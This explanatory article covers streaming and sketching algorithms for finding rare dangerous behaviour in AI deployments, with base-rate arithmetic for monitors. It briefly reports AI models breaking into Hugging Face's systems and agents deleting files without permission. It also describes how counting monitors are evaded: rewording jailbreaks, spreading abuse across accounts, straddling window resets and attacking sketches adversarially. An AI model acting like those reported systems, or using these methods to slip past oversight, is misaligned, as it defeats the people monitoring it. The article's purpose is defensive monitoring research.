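# Finding rare dangerous behaviour in large AI deployments with streaming and sketching algorithms

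## The problem: a few dangerous events among billions

A streaming algorithm reads a long sequence of data once, in order, and keeps only a small summary of it. Computer scientists developed these algorithms for databases and network traffic, where data arrived faster than a machine could store or reread it. Companies that run large AI systems now have a similar problem. Their models handle billions of requests a day. Nearly all are harmless, but a few may involve something dangerous, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) breaking into another company's computers. No staff could read every request, so finding the dangerous ones depends on automatic methods that count, score, sample or summarise. These methods differ widely in which kinds of rare behaviour they find and miss.

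Rare behaviour here means behaviour that occurs in a tiny fraction of interactions, possibly only one. A monitor is any automatic system that checks whether an interaction is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists several kinds, including content filters, language models prompted to classify text, classifiers trained for the purpose, and probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations as it runs.

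### A deployment as a stream

A deployment produces several kinds of events. A user sends a prompt and the model returns an answer. An agent makes tool calls, for instance to search the web, run code or send a message. The account also has data, such as its age, payment method and the network address it connects from. These events form a stream x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, a sequence in order of arrival that an algorithm processes once without storing all of it.

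Each event has some content and one or more keys, which are the labels an algorithm counts it under. The same tool call can be counted under an account, a prompt template and a type of tool. The choice of key matters when, for example, a thousand accounts each send one copy of the same jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. Counting by template gives the jailbreak a total of a thousand, but counting by account gives each account a count of only one, which doesn't look unusual.

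An account is also not the same as a person. One person may have several accounts, devices or browser cookies, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledges in a study that these can produce duplicates in its audience figures, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. A single business account, meanwhile, may carry requests from thousands of people. OpenAI had more than two million business customers in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

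The most direct public figure for the size of the stream is more than a year old. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises work by researchers from Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, who found that ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or some 29,000 a second. The service then had over 700 million weekly users. By 2 November 2026 it had 1.2 billion, OpenAI's Adam Fry told an interviewer, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If each weekly user still sent about 3.6 messages a day, as in 2025, the total would be roughly 4.3 billion messages a day. The true number may well be higher, because people tend to use the service more as they get used to it. In the data behind OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

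Messages are only part of the traffic. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that software built on Google's models was sending nearly 32 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a minute through the company's programming interface, 40% more than three months before. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day. Agents add traffic that user counts do not capture, since one instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on a single mathematical problem, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures.

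### Four things to look for

The dangerous part of such a stream can take at least four forms, and a method suited to one may be useless for another.

The simplest case to describe is a single catastrophic interaction, in which somebody asks once for a synthesis route, the model gives it, and harm follows from that answer alone. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, warns that for high-stakes risks "even a single failure can be catastrophic". It therefore focuses on the probability that at least one of n outputs shows the behaviour, whatever the average output looks like. Because the event happens only once, a monitor can't rely on repetition and has to recognise it from its content.

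Suppose a model does something harmful in one interaction out of a million. A test with 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of showing it, while a day with a billion interactions will contain about 1,000 instances. Jones and colleagues point out that safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so a failure can first appear after release even if users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. They also found that many prompts that nearly always produce a refusal will produce the harmful answer if sampled enough times. Tests can also miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company let some of its staff use a model trained for long tasks, they encountered failures that its pre-deployment tests had not caught, and the company paused access.

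Recurrence makes the search easier, because finding one instance may be enough to find the cause. A random sample of a million of the billion interactions has a 63% chance of containing at least one of the 1,000 instances, but only a 0.1% chance of containing a catastrophic interaction that happened once.

A model's behaviour can change slowly without any single interaction looking wrong. A coding agent might ask permission before deleting files in 98% of cases in March and in 91% by June, and each deletion without permission would look like an ordinary lapse. Detecting this change requires a record of how often the agent asked before. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI reviews the warnings that monitors raised during internal use of its most capable models to see whether the models' underlying behaviour has shifted. Behaviour can also change within one long session. IT Brief New Zealand reported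 that OpenAI altered a model's training after finding that the model retained instructions less reliably over long runs.

Finally, people can spread an activity over many accounts. Sophia (2026), reporting for Reuters, described several accounts that used OpenAI's models to pose as law firms and impersonate real attorneys and US law enforcement, targeting victims of earlier fraud. Asking a language model to write a letter from a law firm is an ordinary request. The evidence was in what the accounts had in common, which a monitor cannot detect if it checks one conversation at a time.

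### Frequent, unusual and dangerous

Much of the literature on streams concerns frequent or unusual events, which are not necessarily dangerous. An algorithm can compute both properties from the stream alone, because frequency is a count relative to the total and unusualness is a distance from the rest of the data. Danger, however, depends on what happens in the world after the AI answers, which the stream records only in part or not at all.

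Most behaviour that is common in a deployment is harmless. By UNU's figures, about one ChatGPT message in ten in mid-2025, or some 250 million a day, involved tutoring. Even a common topic that sounds suspicious may be mostly innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that, for every scam operation the company had disrupted since its previous threat report, it also saw its model helping people to recognise the scam and protect themselves. A rise in conversations about a particular fraud could mean that more people are attempting it or that more people have learned to be wary of it.

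Most unusual activity is harmless. In OpenAI's adoption data, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage gains in their share of ChatGPT's users between July 2023 and June 2026. A detector trained on 2023 traffic might well give high anomaly scores to homework questions in Burmese. Dangerous activity can also look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a set of accounts that appeared to belong to a Cambodian operation and used ChatGPT to translate messages and write comments for a romance-baiting scheme, in which swindlers court their victims online before taking their money. Translation and short, friendly comments are typical uses of ChatGPT.

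A text can also be rare without being unusual. Almost every text of a few hundred words occurs only once, so if the whole text is used as the key for counting, nearly every count is one and a low count carries no information. Low counts become informative only with a coarser key, such as the type of tool call, but a coarse key may group the dangerous event with millions of harmless ones.

Counts and distances are still useful for deciding where to look. People who abuse a system at scale often automate, which produces repetition, and a malfunctioning agent may make calls that no working agent makes. Both patterns take little compute to detect, but they don't prove that an event is dangerous, so a person or an automated system still has to read the content.

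### Memory, delay and privacy

An operator who wants to keep everything and examine it later can add machines, but this eases some of the three limits more than others.

Memory is the weakest of these reasons for using streaming algorithms. The text of most AI deployments can be stored, unlike the data these algorithms were classically meant for. A billion interactions a day at 4 kilobytes each come to 4 terabytes a day, or about 1.5 petabytes a year. One large hard drive holds several days of this text. Four kilobytes hold about 650 words of English, which is ample for a short exchange but far too little for an agent that reads whole files. Google's 46 trillion tokens a day, at roughly 4 bytes per token, would come to about 184 terabytes, which is still manageable for a company that builds data centres.

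Small summaries are useful in other cases, such as when there are very many keys to count. An exact counter for each of 1.2 billion accounts, with 8 bytes for the name and 8 for the count, takes about 19 gigabytes and fits in the memory of one server. But suppose an operator wants to find copied prompts by counting every run of eight consecutive words. A 650-word interaction contains over 640 such runs, so a billion interactions of that length contain over 640 billion. If most of them are distinct, an exact table needs more than 10 terabytes, over twice the size of the text itself. A sketch, a small data structure that gives approximate answers about a stream with a stated error, needs far less memory.

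Summaries also help when a system must decide immediately. Reading 4 terabytes from a drive at 200 megabytes a second takes about five and a half hours. Reading from many drives in parallel is faster, but a system that must decide within a fraction of a second whether an account has sent the same request too often needs the count ready in fast memory. Finally, when the operator is not allowed to keep the text, a summary is the only record left.

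Storing text costs much less than examining it with a capable model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, monitoring adds about 20% to the computing OpenAI uses during development.

Because checking an answer takes time, a company must choose between blocking it and reviewing it afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats the two as separate layers of defence. Blocking safeguards check a user's request or a model's action and stop dangerous ones immediately. Monitoring involves looking for abnormal behaviour, investigating it and intervening where necessary. Once a model is on general release, the company also relies on later investigation, in which AI agents and human reviewers together search for users involved in cyberattacks, biological misuse or the illicit copying of models,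 and for cases where the model itself has misbehaved. According to 日本時事新聞, this slower work lets investigators combine information from several accounts.

A blocking monitor can use only the data that has arrived so far. It must either judge an answer before the model has finished writing it or make the user wait until the answer is complete. A reviewer working a day later can see the whole conversation, the conversations that followed and perhaps the other accounts, but if the model has already given out a synthesis route, closing the account will not undo the disclosure. The delay an operator can accept depends on what it is looking for. A day may matter little for a fraud that takes weeks to develop, but for a single catastrophic answer the acceptable delay is close to zero.

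Stopping a model also takes time. For its research workloads, OpenAI has built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the order. The delay comes from cached permission checks, and the company is trying to remove it. In mid-2025, ChatGPT users sent about a million messages every 35 seconds. The longer delays tend to come before the order. After its models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI conceded that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

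Privacy limits the search less uniformly, because "access to conversations" can mean four different things. An operator that runs the model on its own machines necessarily collects the prompt, since the model needs it to produce an answer. But the operator doesn't have to retain the prompt. It can compute a score or update a count as the text passes, then discard the text. The score or count remains, but nobody can later run a better monitor over the old traffic or check whether an alarm was justified. Where a law or contract forbids retention, the operator has to know in advance what it is looking for.

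Staff read a smaller share still. OpenAI uses prompts to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse, and has said it relies on both automated systems and human reviewers, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. The company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* mentions classifiers, rules, content review systems, and manual and automated analysis. A company can scan everything automatically while its staff read very little, and most users would probably regard automated scanning quite differently from human reading.

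Companies publish only a small part of their usage data. To analyse how use deepens over time, OpenAI drew a 0.1% sample of users, excluded anyone it had banned, and used a classifier to sort their messages into 53 categories. This method is reasonable for studying adoption but nearly useless for finding danger. If 100 different users had each done one dangerous thing, a 0.1% sample would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, even before banned users were excluded. The dangerous messages would then be labelled something like "writing" or "coding". Outside researchers studying rare misuse therefore depend on the cases that companies choose to describe.

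### The base rate

Suppose an operator runs a monitor over every interaction. The monitor's sensitivity is the share of dangerous interactions it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless interactions it flags. The people who deal with the alarms care about precision, which is the share of flagged interactions that are dangerous. Precision depends on the monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate, and also on how common dangerous interactions are.

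Let a day's traffic contain N = 1 billion interactions, of which D = 100 are dangerous. The 100 is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Let the sensitivity s be 90% and the false positive rate f be 0.1%, which would be a respectable result in many fields. The monitor flags sD = 90 of the dangerous interactions. It also flags f(N − D), or about a million, of the harmless ones. Precision is

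sD / (sD + f(N − D)) = 90 / 1,000,090 ≈ 0.009%.

About one alarm in 11,000 is real. If a reviewer needs one minute per alarm, reviewing a day's alarms takes nearly 17,000 hours, the work of about 2,100 people on eight-hour shifts. If the monitor instead blocks the answers it flags, it refuses a million harmless requests a day.

An alarm multiplies the odds that an interaction is dangerous by s/f = 900, but those odds start at one in ten million, so they rise only to about 9 in 100,000. Increasing sensitivity to 100% would let the monitor find all 100 dangerous interactions, but precision would rise only to 0.01%. Precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise no more false alarms than its current 90 hits, so f would have to fall to 90 / 999,999,900, or about 9 in 100 million.

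| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision, with 90 hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 0.0009% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 0.009% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 8% |
| 9 in 100 million | 90 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 90% |

Such low rates are hard to reach with a single monitor, which is one reason developers build cascades, in which monitors that use little compute pass suspicious cases to monitors that use more. The rates are also hard to verify. In a test on ten million harmless interactions, a monitor with a rate of 9 in 100 million would raise about one false alarm, which is too few to distinguish that rate from one several times as high. Sensitivity is even harder to measure on live traffic. Reviewers find the 90 hits when they check the flagged interactions, but the 10 misses stay among the 999 million interactions that nobody reviewed,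 so the operator has no direct way of knowing whether there were 10 misses or 10,000.

The calculation treats each interaction separately, which is right when a single answer could be catastrophic. When dangerous behaviour is repeated, counting flags by account can help. If all 100 dangerous interactions come from one account that sends nothing else, the monitor flags that account about 90 times, while a harmless account with 100 messages gets 0.1 flags on average. The same mediocre monitor can then identify the offender easily, provided that its errors are independent. Often they are not, because a toxicologist or a fraud investigator may trigger the same false alarm every working day. An offender can also hide the pattern by spreading the 100 messages across 100 accounts. Each account then gets at most one flag, and hundreds of thousands of harmless accounts also have one.

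## Counting frequent items in little memory, from 1982

The oldest relevant algorithms find heavy hitters, the keys that make up more than a chosen fraction of a stream. In an AI deployment, a heavy hitter could be an account that sends one request in ten thousand, or a jailbreak template that thousands of people have copied. An exact list requires a counter for every key. The algorithms below use far fewer counters, but their counts can be wrong by up to a known limit. That limit is small compared with the whole stream, but it can be many times a rare key's true count.

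### A few labelled counters

According to Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou's *Finding the Frequent Items in Streams of Data* (2009), the problem goes back to 1980, when Boyer and Moore found a way to identify the majority choice among many votes with one stored name and one counter. Misra and Gries (1982), in *Finding Repeated Elements*, extended the method to every key that accounts for more than 1/k of a list. Their algorithm keeps at most k − 1 counters, each labelled with a key, and handles each event in one of three ways:

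- If the event's key has a counter, add one to it.
- If the key has no counter but one is free, label that counter with the key and set it to one.
- If no counter is free, subtract one from every counter, free those that reach zero, and discard the event.

Each subtraction removes k events with k different keys, namely the new event and one from each counter. A stream of n events contains at most n/k such groups, so no key can lose more than n/k from its count. Any key that occurred more than n/k times must therefore still have a counter at the end. A rare key may have one too, so Misra and Gries read the list a second time to count the candidates exactly, which an operator can do only if it has kept the data.

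*Efficient Computation of Frequent and Top-k Elements in Data Streams*, by Metwally, Agrawal and El Abbadi, introduced Space-Saving in 2005. The algorithm came out of internet advertising, where a broker handling 70 million records an hour wanted to know which users clicked often. It keeps k labelled counters. When a key without a counter arrives and no counter is free, the algorithm relabels the smallest counter with the new key and adds one to it. The new key inherits the old key's count, which the algorithm records as the largest possible error. Every event adds one to a single counter, so the counters sum to the number of events, n, and the smallest cannot exceed n/k. No count is too high by more than n/k, and every key that occurred more often than the smallest counter's value has a counter.

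Suppose agents make ten tool calls of five types, in the order A B A C A D A B A E. Each algorithm has two counters and processes the calls as follows.

| Event | Misra–Gries | Space-Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1: A | A 1 | A 1 |
| 2: B | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B 1 |
| 3: A | A 2, B 1 | A 2, B 1 |
| 4: C | A 1 | A 2, C 2 |
| 5: A | A 2 | A 3, C 2 |
| 6: D | A 2, D 1 | A 3, D 3 |
| 7: A | A 3, D 1 | A 4, D 3 |
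| 8: B | A 2 | A 4, B 4 |
| 9: A | A 3 | A 5, B 4 |
| 10: E | A 3, E 1 | A 5, E 5 |

Both algorithms find A, which occurred five times. Misra–Gries gives it a count of 3 because two subtractions each lowered the count by one. Space-Saving counts A correctly but also gives E a count of 5, although E occurred once. E's recorded error of 4 means that only one of those five occurrences is certain. B occurred twice but has no counter in either column, while E has one only because it came last. If the calls had arrived in a different order, a different rare key would have been left at the end.

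Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou tested these methods on ten million packets of web traffic from a backbone router, split into 20 stretches of half a million. At thresholds from 1% down to 0.01% of the packets in a stretch, Space-Saving reported every key above the threshold and no others, using less than a megabyte of memory. Even at the lowest threshold, a key had to appear about 50 times in a stretch to qualify.

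### Shared counters

A sketch stores counters but no keys. Hash functions assign every possible key to an apparently random position, and many keys share each counter. Count Sketch, which Charikar, Chen and Farach-Colton described in *Finding Frequent Items in Data Streams* in 2002, has several rows of b counters. In each row, one hash function gives a key its position and another gives it a sign, +1 or −1. To record an event, the algorithm adds the key's sign to the key's counter in every row. To estimate a key's count, it multiplies each of the key's counters by the key's sign in that row and takes the median of the results.

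Other keys that share a counter push it up or down with equal probability, so their effects tend to cancel. If the key shares a counter with a very frequent key, that row's estimate will be far off, which is why Charikar and colleagues take the median of the rows' estimates instead of the mean. The typical error of one row is √(F₂/b), where F₂ is the sum of the squares of all the other keys' counts, so halving the error takes four times as many counters.

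Cormode and Muthukrishnan (2003), in *An Improved Data Stream Summary*, removed the signs. In their Count-Min sketch, each event adds one to a counter in every row, and the estimate is the smallest of the key's counters. Since other keys can only add to a counter, the estimate is never too low. With e/ε counters in a row (e is about 2.718), other keys add at most εn/e to a given counter on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance that they add more than εn, which is e times that bound, is at most 1/e. The estimate is too high by more than εn only if this happens in every row, and with ln(1/δ) rows the chance of that is at most δ.

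| Method | Memory | Error of a count |
|---|---|---|
| Misra–Gries | k − 1 labelled counters | too low by at most n/k |
| Space-Saving | k labelled counters | too high by at most n/k |
| Count Sketch | several rows of b counters | either way, typically √(F₂/b) in a row |
| Count-Min | ln(1/δ) rows of e/ε counters | too high by at most εn, with probability 1 − δ |

A sketch can estimate the count of any key it is given, but it cannot list the frequent keys by itself, so Charikar and colleagues keep a separate list of the keys with the highest estimates so far. In Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou's tests, sketches took more memory than labelled counters, and the fastest sketch was five to ten times slower than the fastest counter method. The advantage of sketches is that an operator can add, subtract and combine them freely.

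### What happens to rare keys

A Count-Min sketch with ε and δ both set to one millionth needs 14 rows of about 2.7 million counters each. That is 38 million counters, or some 150 megabytes at four bytes each. Over a day with a billion events, an estimate may be 1,000 too high, so a key that occurred 50 times can get any estimate from 50 to 1,050, and a key that occurred once can get any from 1 to 1,001. Because these ranges overlap, Count-Min's guarantee is too loose to distinguish the two keys. If nearly every key occurs once, keys that share a counter add about 370 to it on average, so both estimates are in the hundreds.

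Space-Saving with a million counters fails more visibly. If all billion keys are different, every counter ends at 1,000 and is labelled with one of the last million keys to arrive, even though each of those keys occurred only once.

Count-Min can guarantee an error below one only if ε is smaller than 1/n. For a billion events, each row then needs more than 2.7 billion counters, so storing every key would take less memory.

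Count Sketch does better on a flat stream like this one. With 2.7 million counters per row and a billion keys that occur once each, its typical error in a row is about 19, and the median of 14 rows would usually reveal a key that occurred 50 times. Braverman, Chestnut and colleagues (2015) describe this advantage more generally in *Beating CountSketch for Heavy Hitters in Insertion Streams*. To find a key that occurs √n times among n keys that occur once each, Count Sketch needs a number of counters per row that does not grow with n, while a method whose error is proportional to the stream's length needs memory that grows with √n.

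This advantage shrinks when the other keys repeat, because F₂ depends on their squared counts. If the same billion events come from ten million keys with 100 events each, the typical error in a row rises to about 190, and the key with 50 events is again lost in the error. But with only ten million keys an operator doesn't need a sketch, because an exact table at 16 bytes per key takes 160 megabytes, about as much as the sketch.

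### Why better algorithms cannot remove the limit

Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou give a short proof that exact answers need memory proportional to the length of the stream. Suppose a small-memory algorithm could report exactly which key, if any, makes up more than half of any stream. It reads N different keys, once each, and then N − 1 copies of some key i. If i was among the N keys, it has now occurred N times out of 2N − 1, which is more than half. If it wasn't, it has occurred N − 1 times, which is less than half. The algorithm's answer therefore shows whether i was in the original set. Since this works for any i, the algorithm's memory must have held the whole set.

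The proof is relevant to rare behaviour because it concerns distinguishing a key that occurred once from one that never occurred. Misra and Gries's method has the same limit when k is set to n, because finding every key that occurs more than once then takes n − 1 counters.

Approximate answers need less memory than exact ones, but there is still a minimum. Metwally and colleagues prove that any deterministic method using labelled counters needs at least 1/(2ε) of them to keep its error below εn, unless there are fewer keys than that. Suppose m + 1 keys occur L times each and the algorithm has only m counters, so at least one key has no counter. The next event could have that key or a completely new one, and the algorithm's memory is the same in both cases, so its estimate must be wrong by about L/2 in at least one of them.

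Wang (2024), in *Tight Streaming Lower Bounds for Deterministic Approximate Counting*, proved a stronger result for every deterministic algorithm, whether or not it uses labelled counters. Any such algorithm that lists the heavy hitters and estimates their counts on every possible stream needs as many bits as Misra–Gries, up to a constant factor. The bound does not apply to randomised algorithms. A random sample gives good estimates of large shares, but it is likely to miss a rare key altogether.

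Randomised methods also need more memory to find rarer keys. A lower bound cited by Braverman and colleagues implies that they need on the order of n/c² bits to find a key that occurs c times among n keys that occur once each. For a billion events, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 bits when c is 1,000, 400,000 bits when c is 50, and 250 million bits when c is 2. When c is 1, the key has the same frequency as the others.

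### Skewed streams and known signatures

These bounds are for the worst case. In most real traffic, a few keys account for much of the volume, and this skew makes frequent keys easier to count. Metwally and colleagues analyse Zipfian streams, in which the key of rank i has a count proportional to 1/i^α. For an error of 1% of the stream, Space-Saving needs 100 counters in general but only 10 if α is 2. With the same α, an error of one millionth of the stream needs 1,000 counters instead of a million.

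Skew helps much less with rare keys. In a billion events with α equal to 2, only about 25,000 keys are frequent enough to occur. Reducing Space-Saving's error to a single event would take about 32,000 counters, more than an exact table would need.

Some newer designs predict which keys will become frequent. In *LLM-Sketch*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to predict from packet headers whether a flow (a series of network packets with a common label) would grow large. Flows predicted to be large get their own counters when space is short, and the rest share a Count-Min sketch. On three datasets of real traffic, the design was on average 7.5 times as accurate as earlier ones. The gain is mainly for large flows, because small ones still share counters. An operator of an AI system could instead reserve exact counters for keys that a monitor flags as suspicious, however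 rare they are. Finding those keys would then depend on how well the monitor recognises them, and the sketch would only save memory on the other keys.

The limits also do not apply to signatures that the operator knows in advance, such as the exact text of a published jailbreak or the address of a server that criminals use. The operator stores these signatures in a table and checks each event against the table as the event arrives. A million signatures at 16 bytes each take 16 megabytes, and the first match can raise an alarm, even if the signature never occurs again. Lookup finds only signatures that somebody has already identified, and it misses them if they have been altered.

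### Keys in AI traffic

Accounts and tool types are few enough to count exactly, but sketches become useful when there are many more keys. Pairing ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users with 50 tool types gives up to 60 billion keys. The web addresses agents visit, the commands they run and the eight-word sequences in prompts are even more numerous.

Counting the same event at several levels often helps. Li and colleagues explain that network engineers add up traffic for whole blocks of internet addresses as well as for single ones. For an AI agent, the levels could be the full web address, the site and the type of tool. If an agent probes 5,000 pages of one hospital's website, each page gets a count of one, which no sketch would detect, but the site gets a count of 5,000. The operator can also weight events, for instance by tokens, so that an account that extracts huge amounts of text stands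 out even if it sends few requests. Counting the different accounts behind a key requires another technique, called distinct counting.

Exact matching fails when people reword a prompt. A hash function sends two texts that differ by one letter to unrelated counters. If a thousand accounts each ask a language model to rephrase the same jailbreak before sending it, the result is a thousand keys, each with a count of one. Counting eight-word runs tolerates a few changes, because each changed word affects only the eight runs that contain it. But in a 650-word prompt, replacing every eighth word, 81 in all, changes every run. Converting the text to lower case and removing punctuation and numbers undoes accidental variation but not paraphrasing.

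A coarser key, such as a topic label from a classifier, groups rewordings of a request under one count, but it also groups them with legitimate questions on the topic. Density sketches, which count texts similar to a given one, are a compromise between counting exact texts and counting topics.

Tool calls are harder to reword than prompts. An agent that sends an email through a fixed interface has to use that interface's name for the operation, and an agent that connects to a server has to give the server's address. But an agent that can run code can write a program that sends the email, and the operator's record may then show only the type "run code".

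### Merging and sliding windows

An operator of a large deployment needs totals across many machines. If two sketches have the same dimensions and hash functions, the operator can merge them by adding their corresponding counters. The result is identical to the sketch one machine would have built from the combined stream. Suppose 50 servers each handle the same template 900 times in a day and report only keys that occur more than 1,000 times. None of them reports the template, but the merged sketch counts all 45,000 events.

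In 2009 Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou still considered it unclear whether labelled counters could be merged without losing accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2012 that they could. Their method combines two Misra–Gries summaries by adding the counts of any keys they share, which leaves up to 2(k − 1) counters. It then subtracts the k-th largest count from every counter and discards those at zero or below. The subtraction takes the same amount from at least k different keys, as an ordinary Misra–Gries subtraction does, so the error stays within n/k for the combined stream. All these methods require the servers to pool their summaries. If the keys are stored on users' own devices and must stay private, the operator needs private heavy-hitter algorithms instead.

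A sliding window limits the count to recent events. One simple way to build it is to start a new sketch each hour, keep the last 24, and add them up to get the day's total. Dropping the oldest sketch removes a full hour of events, so the window moves in one-hour steps. Resetting a single summary every midnight uses less memory but can miss a burst that spans midnight. If the alarm limit is 1,000 requests a day, somebody can send 900 before midnight and 900 after it without triggering the alarm.

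Charikar and colleagues showed that subtracting one period's sketch from another's finds the keys whose counts changed most. Keys with unchanged counts cancel out, and a second pass over the data identifies the ones that remain. An operator could use this after releasing a new model to see which tool calls had become more or less common. The method ranks keys by absolute change, so a harmless call that rises from 10 million to 11 million far outranks a dangerous one that rises from 5 to 50. Finding the largest percentage changes would suit rare behaviour better, but Charikar and colleagues left that problem open.

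### Inputs that depend on earlier outputs

The error bounds for Count Sketch and Count-Min assume that the stream does not depend on the random choice of hash functions. This assumption is reasonable when the traffic comes from people who know nothing about the sketch, but it fails when somebody can observe the system's responses and adapt to them.

Suppose an AI provider slows down any account whose Count-Min estimate passes a limit, and an attacker can tell when this happens. By sending traffic from accounts it controls and watching which others slow down, the attacker can learn which accounts share counters. It can then flood a competitor's counters in every row to get the competitor slowed down. It can't hide its own traffic this way, because Count-Min estimates are never too low. With Count Sketch, however, an attacker who finds keys that share its counters but have the opposite sign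 can send events under those keys to cancel its own count. Doing this in more than half the rows lowers the median too.

In 2013 Hardt and Woodruff proved that the problem is general. They studied how linear sketches, which include Count Sketch and Count-Min, estimate the size of the whole vector of counts (the square root of F₂). For any linear sketch much smaller than the number of possible keys, an attacker who can see the answers can find inputs that make the estimate badly wrong, with only polynomially many queries.

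Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram, Woodruff and Yogev showed in 2020 how to restore the guarantee for streams that only add events. Their method, sketch switching, runs many independent copies of a sketch. It publishes an answer from one copy and repeats that answer until the true value has changed by, for example, 10%. It then switches to a fresh copy, whose hash functions have not influenced any output. A total that grows from one to a billion does so in about 217 steps of 10%, so the method needs about 217 copies. Later in 2020, Hassidim and colleagues reduced the number of copies to roughly its square root, ignoring logarithmic factors, by adding noise that conceals each copy's random choices. Both methods lose much of their advantage when the stream also removes events, because the total can then rise and fall many more times.

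Misra–Gries and Space-Saving need no such repair because they make no random choices. Their error bounds hold for every possible stream, including one that an attacker composes after seeing every counter. Where users have a reason to evade the count, this guarantee may matter more than a sketch's flexibility. But an attacker can still keep an item's count below the error bound, where the algorithm may miss it.

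### RowHammer: a missed heavy hitter that does damage

Some hardware defences use heavy-hitter algorithms to protect computer memory from attack. A memory chip stores data in rows of cells. When a program activates one row many times in quick succession, the electrical disturbance can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Attackers have used this effect, known as RowHammer, to take control of computers. Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 hardware defences and matched most of those that track activations to streaming algorithms. Several designers had reinvented a known algorithm without realising it.

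Here the stream consists of activations, and the key is the row's address. The chip refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds, which repairs the accumulated disturbance, and successive activations in one section of memory must be at least 48 nanoseconds apart. After subtracting refresh time, about 607,000 activations fit into each 32-millisecond window. The lowest number of activations that researchers had found to flip a bit was 4,800. Designers halve this because two neighbours can disturb the same row, and halve it again because an attack can span a counter reset. That leaves 1,200 activations, or 0.2% of the stream, and Misra–Gries with about 500 counters is guaranteed to catch any row activated more often than that. The chip then refreshes that row's neighbours.

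Count-Min never undercounts, so it gives full security even when its estimates are far too high. Overestimates cause false alarms, which waste a little time, whereas a missed row can corrupt data. Designs without a proven bound have fared badly. One such design, DSAC, modifies Space-Saving so that a new row replaces the smallest entry with a probability of only about 1 divided by that entry's count. This stops a flood of different rows from constantly replacing the table's entries. Kim and colleagues describe an attack on this rule with a table of 16 counters. The attacker activates 16 rows about 33,000 times each, which drives up the smallest count, and then spends the rest of the window activating a seventeenth row. That row has a 38% chance of never entering the table, and an attacker who repeats the pattern for a minute is practically certain to succeed.

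Defenders of memory have two advantages that operators of AI systems usually lack: a single activation does no harm, and an attacker cannot change a row's address. The closest parallel in AI traffic is an attacker who sends one forbidden prompt repeatedly until the model complies. If that takes 10,000 attempts in a day of a billion events, Misra–Gries with a million counters is guaranteed to end the day with a count of at least 9,000 for that prompt. If the attacker changes a word each time, every attempt has a new key, and no key's count rises above one.

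## Detecting unusual events in a stream, from the 2000s

Frequency counts work well against floods of traffic but are little help against an intruder who logs in once with a stolen password, or a thief who makes one purchase with somebody else's card, because neither produces a frequent key. From the 2000s, researchers in network security and fraud detection increasingly built streaming methods that compare each event with the rest of the traffic and give it an anomaly score, a number measuring how much it differs from the rest. These methods need no examples of attacks because they rely on the assumption that dangerous events look unusual. This is useful because, as *Arrays of (locality-sensitive) Count Estimators (ACE)* (Luo and Shrivastava, 2017) points out, labelled attacks are usually unavailable and a classifier trained on old ones needs retraining as the traffic changes.

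### Small changes that last

One of the tools they inherited is much older. In 1954 Page introduced the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which detects a small but lasting change in a series of measurements. It stores one number, W. When an event with score x arrives, the algorithm adds x to W and subtracts a fixed allowance k, but never lets W fall below zero:

W ← max(0, W + x − k).

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

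Suppose a monitor gives each of an account's interactions a risk score from 0 to 1, and the scores normally average 0.02. The operator wants to detect a lasting rise to 0.05, so it sets the allowance at 0.035, halfway between the two, and the threshold at 1.5. In normal use, each interaction lowers the sum by 0.015 on average, which keeps it near zero. If the mean score rises to 0.05, each interaction adds 0.015 on average, and the alarm comes after about 100 interactions. A single score of 0.9 adds only 0.865, which is too little to raise an alarm. About 58 ordinary interactions then bring the sum back to zero. An operator worried about a single catastrophic answer therefore needs a separate limit on individual scores.

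*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory of how quickly a change in a stream can be detected. When false alarms are rare, no method can have an average detection delay much below |ln α|/D, where α is the rate of false alarms per observation and D measures how far apart the distributions before and after the change are. CUSUM comes close to this minimum. For normally distributed scores whose mean shifts by s standard deviations, D is s²/2, so a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect.

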